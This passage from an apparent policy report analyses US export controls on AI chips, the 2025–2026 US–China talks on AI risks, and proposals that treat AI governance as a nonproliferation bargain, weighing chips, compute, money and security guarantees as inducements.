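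Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model too. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint lasts at intermediate levels of danger only if this delay in the rival's response is short enough, but lasts however long the delay is when the danger is high. Two governments that agreed on the risks could therefore manage with less inspection than two that did not.

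## US chip controls and the US–China talks on AI

In the models, a leader can share technology, pay its rival, race or hold back. The United States has mostly raced while trying to slow China down. Since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In 2026 the two governments also began talking about the risks of AI, but the talks did not cover chips.

### The first chip controls

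On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse them. The rule also covered chips made abroad with US technology, and the machines that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips themselves. Japan and the Netherlands, which supply much of that machinery, introduced their own controls in 2023. Like the nuclear exporters in the 1970s, the United States needed the other main suppliers to join in.

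The first rule had a large gap because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering the H800, which had the same processing power as the H100, more than three times the threshold, but slower links to other chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

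In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using link speed as a criterion for its controls, which brought the H800 under them. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them. In December 2024 the department added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers could not yet make in quantity.

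### The AI Diffusion Framework

By then US officials were also worried about chips reaching China through other countries, and about who else would build large data centres. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced US chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
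| Second | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Israel and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100 equivalents per country from 2025 to 2027, with ways to earn more |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Licences normally refused |

Each country in the second group had a three-year quota smaller than the computing power that one Chinese site, Huawei's Horinger campus, has now (about 81,000 H100s). A government could double its quota by reaching an agreement with the United States on security and export controls, and companies that met strict security standards could build beyond the national limit. A US cloud company could place at most 7% of its AI compute in any one country in this group.

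The framework still denied China chips, but it offered the second group something closer to a nonproliferation bargain. These countries had not consented to the basic quota, but they could get more chips by accepting US conditions. Most of them were offered the same terms. As in Verdier's model of the NPT, uniform terms give some states more than they need to join and others too little. India and Poland, two very different countries left off the list of 18, both objected.

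The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before most of its rules were due to take effect. The Commerce Department argued that it would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The administration preferred separate deals. Reuters reported that month on a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, at least ten times what the framework would have allowed it over three years. Approvals came more slowly, and in November 2025 the department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips each for one Emirati company and one Saudi company.

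### Selling China the second-best chip

US policy on direct chip sales to China changed several times within a year. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In July it said sales could resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from them. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

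On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and nearly twice the memory, which makes it more than six times as powerful as the H20. A rule in January 2026 provided for case-by-case licences and capped sales to China at half the number sold in the United States.

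Selling the H200 to China loosened US chip denial without making it a bargain over AI, because the United States asked for a share of the revenue but not for any limit on Chinese AI. In the earlier payoff model, a laggard that is short of chips should accept less in exchange for standing aside, and access to better chips would be an obvious offer. By selling the H200 for money, the United States used up part of what it could have offered for restraint.

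China has bought few H200 chips, although the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy them by the Beijing summit in May 2026 (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chip industry (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

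Bessent's explanation is probably right, given how Chinese regulators had treated the H20. The United States had also banned one chip and then allowed it again within three months, so a Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 could not be sure of getting more. And some companies had the better option of renting newer chips outside China.

Chinese companies could legally rent US chips overseas because the chips never entered China. A company in Beijing could train a model in a Malaysian data centre and transfer the weights to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls to cover chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed". Rentals will be harder to police than exports, since a data centre's operator has to know who is really behind each customer,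 and a Chinese company can rent through a foreign subsidiary.

### What the controls have cost China

Data-centre capacity allows a rough estimate of how much AI compute China would have had without the controls. China has over 24 gigawatts of capacity and about 10% of the world's AI compute, while the United States has 56 gigawatts and about 72%. If Chinese data centres held as much AI compute per gigawatt as US ones, China would have about three times as much as it does now, or about 31% of the current world total. The true loss is likely to be smaller, because many Chinese data centres do ordinary computing and US companies would probably have spent more on AI even without the controls.

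By Parrack's figures, a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, tripling China's compute would make its research roughly 75% faster. That is a large effect, and Chinese developers say they feel the shortage of compute. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

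The controls have leaked in at least three ways, the largest known being smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, which would mean smuggling gave China about 50% more compute than it had obtained legally. Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of the estimated number smuggled.

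Huawei also got chips made abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had placed the orders through intermediaries. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about a million chips. In June 2025, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has since expanded production, but the estimate that Nvidia will make about 25 times as much compute this year suggests that the controls on memory and machinery still limit Huawei severely.

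Chinese laboratories have also learned from US models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Export controls on hardware do not prevent this. Distillation still takes compute, and it is more useful for following a leader than for overtaking one, but it helps explain how companies with much less compute can stay months behind instead of years.

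Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, with no clear trend since 2023. The controls may have failed to widen the gap, or they may have stopped China from closing it. The second seems more likely, given how much research depends on compute. Either way, the controls have kept China far behind in chips but not in models. They have probably kept China from overtaking the United States without making it so weak that it would accept whatever Washington offered.

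### China's offer to other countries

In July 2026 China made a counter-offer to third countries, proposing AI partnerships with 28 of them. A year earlier, Premier Li Qiang had already proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

The offer matters because export denial works less well once the target becomes a supplier itself, as the nuclear exporters found. A government that dislikes US conditions can use Chinese models and run them on whatever chips it has. China can supply models and training fairly cheaply, since many of its best models are free to download. But it has few AI chips to spare, so a country that wants a very large data centre still has to deal with the United States. Washington therefore has a strong position in compute but a much weaker one in everything else the 28 countries might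 want.

### A protocol that only one side announced

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments held no more for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the stall on mismatched delegations, with political officials on one side and technical experts on the other. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while the US saw them as a way to manage security risks.

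Talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A month earlier Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and US banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Bessent announced that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder reports that Bessent said the United States would put its own practices and values into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world".

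China's account was more modest. On 19 May its foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's statement did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. It confirmed only that the two sides would talk, although The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* describes it as confirming what Bessent had said. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "common welfare" and of promoting AI as well as governing it.

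If the two governments ever write the protocol, it will be an agreement between two leading powers to restrict third parties, much as the superpowers settled the NPT's prohibition between themselves. It would be joint denial rather than a nonproliferation bargain, because criminals and terrorists would not consent to it and would get nothing in return.

But it would also restrict China more than the US. The simplest way for a criminal group to get a strong model is to download one, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading US companies keep theirs closed. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that in October Bessent described Chinese models as 80% or 90% as powerful as US ones and available anywhere "without guardrails". A ban on publishing dangerous weights would formally apply to both countries,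 but it would mostly change what Chinese companies do. It would also hurt countries that rely on downloaded models, and they could reasonably ask for something in return.

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping open-source policy, export controls and access to US models out of the talks. They want a technical exchange on shared problems such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. This would make the talks easier to start, but a protocol on non-state actors that does not cover published weights would leave open the main route by which those actors can get AI models.

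### The September agreement

On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington three days later, and when it ended both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and their wording is similar enough to show that the two governments negotiated the text.

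The US and Chinese governments' texts differ slightly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments' texts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and for another round in or by November. Neither text's passage on AI includes the protocol that Bessent had announced in May.

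These two items are the firmest results of the year, since both governments confirmed them in writing, but they don't limit either government. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two weeks after Bessent's meeting in New York, Brown still described the notification process as something he planned to propose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups set up there. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

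An incident channel can still be useful. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose that a Chinese company's AI agents broke into a US power utility during a test that went wrong. US officials would have to decide within hours whether China's government had ordered it. A prompt message from Beijing would not prove its innocence, but it would be better than silence. Because sending the message would not require China to give up anything, the channel is little evidence of whether either government would accept a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit any missiles.

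Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. These were US expectations, and the September texts committed China only to exchanging views. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, so it is unclear whether his government would have accepted much more.

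### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, does not include that agreement. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This principle is broader, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view rather than a joint position. The joint result it reports is a decision to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence", while Trump asks for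 more cooperation on "super intelligence", so China seems to accept the new term only when quoting Trump.

China may well have agreed in private to what Bessent described, since it has accepted something similar before. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. The 2026 version would also cover conventional operations, but so far the only source for it is one official's television interview.

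| Item | US account | Chinese account | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, May | The two sides will set up best practices to keep the strongest models from non-state actors | A government dialogue on AI, with no mention of a protocol | Third parties, and companies that publish weights |
| Dialogue, September | Agreed | Agreed | Nobody |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed | Nobody |
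| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI should stay under human control, according to Xi | Both countries, equally |

If both governments accept it, the military statement would be a form of mutual restraint, and it is the only item in the table that would limit the United States and China in the same way. It would restrict how they use AI but let them keep making it more capable, which makes it easier for the leading country to accept. In this sense, Bessent was right to argue that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

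The arrangement is also very loose. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major operations only. The first version covers a strike on a single vehicle, but the second might not. Neither version specifies what a human has to do. An officer with an hour to approve 120 AI-selected targets has only 30 seconds for each, but would still be involved in the decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

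Inspectors could do little to check compliance with the statement, because the same weapon can operate with or without a human decision, and switching between the two may take only a software change. The statement therefore depends on each side having its own reasons to comply. Both sides may have such reasons in large operations, since no president or party leader wants a machine to start a war. In air defence or drone combat, where a pause of a few seconds can lose the engagement, each side has more reason to remove the human and to suspect that the other already has.

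The next chance to clarify any of this is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The two governments also have tariffs and an expiring trade truce to settle there, so AI may get little time.

### Does China talk because the United States leads?

In May, Bessent said that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI because the United States was in the lead, and that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead (*China Economy*, 2026). A month later he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If he is right that the US lead made the talks possible, controls that widen that lead also make China more cooperative.

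This argument has some merit. A country that is behind in a race and expects to lose has more to gain from an agreement. A Chinese government with a long lead would plausibly see little reason to discuss guardrails with Washington.

But the same reasoning applies to the United States. If countries in the lead do not bother with talks, the United States should have stayed away, yet Bessent proposed the incident channel. Something other than being behind must make a government want to talk. In Stafford and Trager's example, too, the leader made a deal only in the middle of the range, where it still had some reason to fear losing.

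The timing of the talks also counts against him. Since 2023 the two governments have met once, stopped for two years and resumed in May 2026. The US lead in models hardly changed over that period, so it cannot explain why they resumed. But the danger had changed. Mythos had shown that a model could threaten banks and other essential systems, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds the long gap in official talks remarkable partly because incidents involving frontier models were increasing.

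Bessent himself gave a different explanation in October, telling Axios that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open models were. He cited an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and said that such events had made them take the technology seriously. He also said that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and attacks by non-state groups using cyber or biological weapons. On this account, China came to the talks because of both its own progress in AI and the danger it shared with the United States. Beijing also has a worry that Washington doesn't share. Brown reports that China's spy chief warned in September that AI could be used against the government in information warfare.

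Neither explanation neatly fits China's record on nuclear weapons, where it has refused to negotiate because it was behind. But those talks were meant to limit its arsenal, whereas the AI dialogue involves only an exchange of views, which a country that is behind can accept without giving up its chance of catching up. China's willingness to talk about AI is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a limit while it is behind, and Bessent's explanation does not make that evidence stronger.

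Ordinary diplomacy also explains part of China's willingness to talk about AI. A government that wants calmer relations with Washington gives up almost nothing by agreeing to an AI dialogue, whatever it thinks of the risks. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi brings up AI last, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. Fudan University analysts judged that the May summit mattered less for immediate results than for a continuing dialogue and a shared sense of where the limits lie. At the end of September, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep up the exchanges (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

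The US lead probably did more to shape the terms of the talks than to bring them about. Chinese commentators object strongly to the chip controls. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a Chinese state media commentary on the September agreement, argues that technology barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. Yet China agreed to a dialogue that left the controls alone. When Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi still met Trump, and Xinhua called the meeting positive. A country with more bargaining power might have refused to talk without relief from the controls.

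China has tolerated the controls while the United States has asked it only to exchange views and answer a hotline. It may stop tolerating them if Washington asks it to restrict open models or slow its research. China would then have much more reason to ask for chips in return, and the few orders for the H200 suggest that it would want access that the United States could not withdraw a few months later.

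## Proposed AI deals in which leaders restrict others and share benefits

Two well-known proposals for a nonproliferation bargain on AI use access to advanced chips as the main incentive. Only countries that accepted common safety rules could buy the chips. Many countries can already buy them without accepting such rules, so the proposals also depend on a threat to cut off countries that refuse.

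### Chips in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found a group whose members make three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that profit most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Together, they would control chips, cloud computing and model weights to keep non-members from building, buying or stealing high-risk models. The proposal's name comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

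Each commitment supports the others. Benefit sharing compensates members for accepting regulation, and the controls stop outsiders with laxer rules from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to frontier hardware and software.

Unlike the NPT, which gives five states a right that the others lack, O'Keefe's plan would let any member train a frontier model if it met the safety standards. In practice, almost none could afford to. The United States would accept a degree of mutual restraint by applying the rules to its own companies, but the rules would govern how safely those companies build and would not stop them from staying ahead. O'Keefe concedes that the plan would be harder to apply if governments developed frontier AI themselves, because they might regulate their own projects less strictly than private ones.

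Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, works out the chip controls in more detail. The proposed Secure Chips Agreement follows Article III of the NPT, under which members export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only if inspectors can check it. Members of the agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the standards of a new International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, the agency would check compliance and help members use the technology, for example by training people and building up their compute. A state that failed to comply could start buying again once it did.

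Belfield would build the agreement in four stages:

1. Governments give every advanced chip a unique number and keep a register of owners. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Companies record who is responsible for each chip as it changes hands, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chipmakers add security features, such as a way to check where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.
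4. Members stop large sales to states that do not take part in the agency.

The first three stages would tighten the existing US chip controls, and only the last would create a bargain. Washington could therefore stop after the third, with stronger restrictions in place and no obligation to share anything.

Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together. The allies would contribute money, cheap energy, researchers from Britain and Canada, and the chip industries of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In return they would get access to the models and a say in decisions. They have bargaining power because the United States needs their suppliers and they could threaten to start a project without it. Belfield admits that this threat is weak, since the East Asian allies depend on US protection.

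With that project in place, countries would fall into three tiers. Allies that control part of the chip supply would share in frontier AI, other compliant states would get chips and technical help, and the rest would get neither. Belfield expects the last group to fall behind quickly. A stockpile of AI chips becomes outdated within a few years, whereas uranium can be stored indefinitely.

### Keeping AI from terrorists

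In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use nonproliferation more narrowly, to keep dangerous AI from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage, which would deter either from trying to dominate the other by building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Such threats do not work on terrorists, so governments have to limit what terrorists can get.

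Under the plan, sellers would need a licence for each high-end chip and would report every resale or move. Inspectors and tamper-evident cameras would check that the chips stayed where their owners said they were, and the chips could shut down if someone took them across a border without permission. Companies would secure model weights against theft by terrorists and disloyal staff, though not by a superpower's spies. Governments would also agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

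The targets of these measures would get nothing and would not be asked to consent, so the measures amount to joint denial by several governments. China's reason to take part would be its own safety. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States wants Russia, its rival, to keep track of its bomb material because neither country gains if the material goes missing. They also mention the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse, which suggests that states sometimes need funding to act on a shared interest.

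Shared interest may be enough to secure China's cooperation on chips, since China does not want to arm terrorists. It is less likely to secure a ban on publishing model weights, because the ban would mainly burden Chinese companies and the countries that download their models. The strategy offers neither China nor those countries anything in return.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence Strategy |
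|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up what? | All members accept safety rules for frontier models | All members accept the agency's rules and track their chips | Chip buyers accept tracking; developers do not publish the most dangerous weights |
| Who keeps the frontier? | Companies that meet the rules, nearly all of them American | A US-led project with allies, if they build it | The United States and China, each able to sabotage the other |
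| What do members receive? | Some mix of model access, compute, training and cash | The right to buy chips, and help from the agency | Less risk of terrorism |
| What happens to outsiders? | No advanced chips, cloud computing or high-risk models | No large chip purchases until they comply | Denial of chips and dangerous models to terrorists and pariah states |

O'Keefe proposes the most generous deal of the three but names no sums. The recipients would help decide what they get. This is sensible, since a country without reliable electricity has different needs from one with its own software industry, but it also leaves the hardest part of the negotiation for later.

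Hatz notes that plans built around a club of advanced states risk deepening a global hierarchy, a complaint critics also make about the NPT. Belfield accepts that the agreement would invite this criticism, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access. The reply is that US export controls already shut some countries out completely, and the agreement would at least give them a way to regain access. This is a fair answer for China, but it does not help a country that can buy chips now, because the agreement would attach conditions to access it already has.

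### What the leaders could offer

A good inducement would be valuable to the laggard, hard for the leader to take back, and no help in building what the laggard had renounced. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed deal would let a state break its promises and keep the shared chips and model weights. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns of the opposite risk, that a recipient could come to depend on a benefit and then lose it. Solving both problems is hard because whatever a member could keep after an unfair expulsion, it could also keep after cheating.

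| Inducement | Worth to the laggard | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it help build a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High for a poor state, low for a rival | Future payments, yes; past ones, no | Indirectly, if it buys chips or talent |
| Access to models on the provider's servers | High where nothing else is as good | Yes, at once | A little, because the laggard can train its own model on the answers |
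| Compute | High for most states | Rented compute, at once; delivered chips, only if they need the leader's approval to run | Yes, in large amounts |
| Know-how | High for a state with chips and engineers | No | Yes, more directly than anything else here |
| Security guarantee | High for a state with a dangerous neighbour | Yes, at some cost to the leader's other alliances | No |
| Vote over frontier development | High if binding, low if advisory | Easily, unless the members share technical control | Only if voters see technical secrets |
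| Limit on the leader | Very high for a rival, moderate for others | Yes, though a rival could then drop its own limit | No |

Access through a provider's servers is the safest technical offer for the leader, but companies already sell it in most countries, so it has the same weakness as the NPT's promise of civilian nuclear technology, which states could often get without joining the treaty. A discount would still matter to poorer users. Dennis and colleagues calculated that sending a million tokens (pieces of words) to a leading model and getting a million back cost about $18 at late-2024 prices. That was about 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were already falling fast, so a subsidy would be worth less each year.

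Compute is more flexible, since a country can use it to run a hospital's software or to train a model in its own language. The leader can limit the danger by offering compute only for running models. O'Keefe includes this among the possible benefits, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check what kind of work customers are doing. But a government that rents compute abroad can lose it in a day, whereas it could keep using chips on its own soil after a dispute.

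The security features in Belfield's third stage would remove that protection. One of them makes a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a signed certificate from another party, which could be the exporting government. This would be a strong safeguard against smuggling, but it would also let Washington switch off a member's data centres, and accepting that would be a large concession for a country that has just paid for them.

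Belfield describes another feature that could help the weaker states. A large group of chips would begin a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it, so each party would hold a veto. Belfield proposes this mainly to make stolen chips useless, but if the leader installed it in its own data centres, other members would have a vote over frontier development that the leader could not simply ignore. It is hard to imagine the United States giving foreign governments such a veto today. A lesser role, such as a seat on a committee that reviews safety tests, would be much easier to grant, but the leader could also disregard it much more easily.

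The leader can almost never take back know-how it has shared, but the recipient can still lose it. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A training programme may end up supplying engineers to the country that paid for it. Recipients may also be unable to use other resources, because chips are of little use without engineers and electricity, and about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), published at Oxford, therefore sets out what recipient countries need in place first. It combines redistribution of AI's profits, transfers of technology and skills, and nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities.

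Sharing money avoids these bottlenecks, but governments have a poor record of giving it. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. In 2024, the State Department announced an American-led partnership to spread AI to developing countries. It promised $100 million, less than the ozone treaty's fund has approved in an average year. A leader can also stop regular payments more easily as the recipient falls behind, for the reasons given in the discussion of the technology-sharing model. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries. The leader would find it harder to stop these payments if an independent trustee held the shares from the start. This would suit a state that does not intend to race, but a rival could take the dividends and continue its own research.

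None of the three proposals offers a security guarantee, even though guarantees have the most consistent record of discouraging nuclear weapons programmes. A defence pact would not help a state train a model, and many US allies already have such a pact. The leader could promise states without a pact that it would not use its superior AI against them, but they would have no way to check this, and Ukraine's experience gives them little reason to trust such a promise.

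The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggests reducing other countries' demand for frontier compute. The United States would help them get useful AI applications, so that they felt less need for large national computing projects, and would design separate partnerships for states such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. This would serve the leader's interests, because medical and farming applications are valuable but don't bring anyone closer to building a frontier model. But it would make the problem worse for a state whose main fear is dependence on foreign technology.

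### A middle-income state decides whether to sign

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration withdrew, put most countries in a middle group with limited access to US chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A hypothetical country in this group has 50 million people, an annual output of $400 billion and no frontier laboratory. It must decide whether to sign an agreement like the Secure Chips Agreement for five years. The figures below are invented and cover all five years.

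- With a steady supply of chips, AI adds 1% to the country's output, or $20 billion.
- Inspections, security and record-keeping cost a member $1 billion. The leaders pay it $1 billion in advance as benefit sharing, which covers that cost.
- Outside the agreement, the country runs open-weight models on older or Chinese chips and gains $12 billion.
- If the leader cuts a member off early in the term, the member has to rebuild services that it designed around US technology, and it ends up with only $4 billion.

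This country loses nothing by giving up frontier development, because it could not have afforded it. Belfield expects the data centre for a frontier model in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which is comparable to the country's annual GDP.

If *p* is the chance of a cut-off, signing is worth 20 − 16*p* billion dollars on average. This is more than the $12 billion an outsider gets if *p* is below 50%. The country could also spend another $1 billion so that its services can run on open models and other suppliers' chips. A member with this backup would have $19 billion if the supply continued. After a cut-off it would have $11 billion, which is what an outsider gets minus the cost of the backup.

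| Value of staying out | Signing pays without a backup if *p* is below | Signing pays with a backup if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 50% | 87.5% |
| $18 billion | 12.5% | 50% |

As open models improve, the country has less to lose by staying out, so it needs more confidence in the leader before it will sign. But open models also make signing safer, because a member that can fall back on them loses less if the leader cuts it off.

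They also change what the leader should offer. Suppose staying out is worth $18 billion and the leader pays an extra $1 billion in advance. Without a backup, the payment raises the highest cut-off risk the country will accept only from 12.5% to about 19%. If the country spends that $1 billion on a backup, it gets $20 billion when the supply continues and $18 billion after a cut-off, so signing never leaves it worse off than staying out. A leader that wants signatures might therefore do best to pay for members' backups, although it would lose some leverage over those members.

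The example leaves out the country's present position. If it can buy chips freely today, it already gains the $20 billion without signing. The agreement then makes signing attractive mainly by reducing the value of staying out to $12 billion, and the payment only covers the cost of compliance. Dennis and colleagues warn about leading states imposing new trade controls and then presenting their removal as a benefit. Under this report's definitions, such an arrangement is closer to denial than to a nonproliferation bargain. A country might still sign, but it would have good reason to look for another supplier, and O'Keefe expects China to make competing offers with fewer conditions.

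A state that could build a frontier model would weigh the offers differently, because it would be giving up something valuable. If it valued its own programme at $30 billion, all the offers in the example would be far too low.

### Is AI too general for a nuclear model?

Some critics think the whole approach is a mistake. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways that matter for control.

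AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons, so controls on it would mainly affect ordinary commerce.

AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state needs to build a bomb and few can make. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, competitors learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. A trained model is software, which people can copy without limit, and companies earn money by distributing it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which can work only while its members control something nobody else can get.

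Lastly, the value of AI rises gradually. A slightly weaker model is only slightly less useful, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a state's position. They acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and existing regulators in the industries that use AI.

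Belfield answers that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. The controls would also leave ordinary computers and telephones unaffected, because advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

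This deals with part of the first objection. A treaty could cover AI chips without regulating computing in general, but it could not easily separate safe uses from dangerous ones. The same chips that run a bank's customer service can train a dangerous model. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

Later evidence has weakened both sides' claims about chip scarcity. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found relatively little smuggling, but Epoch AI later estimated that the amount was large. Horowitz and Kahn called the dominance of a few firms temporary, but Nvidia still makes far more compute than Huawei. Chips are scarce enough that a cartel could hold a large country back for years, though it could not shut that country out.

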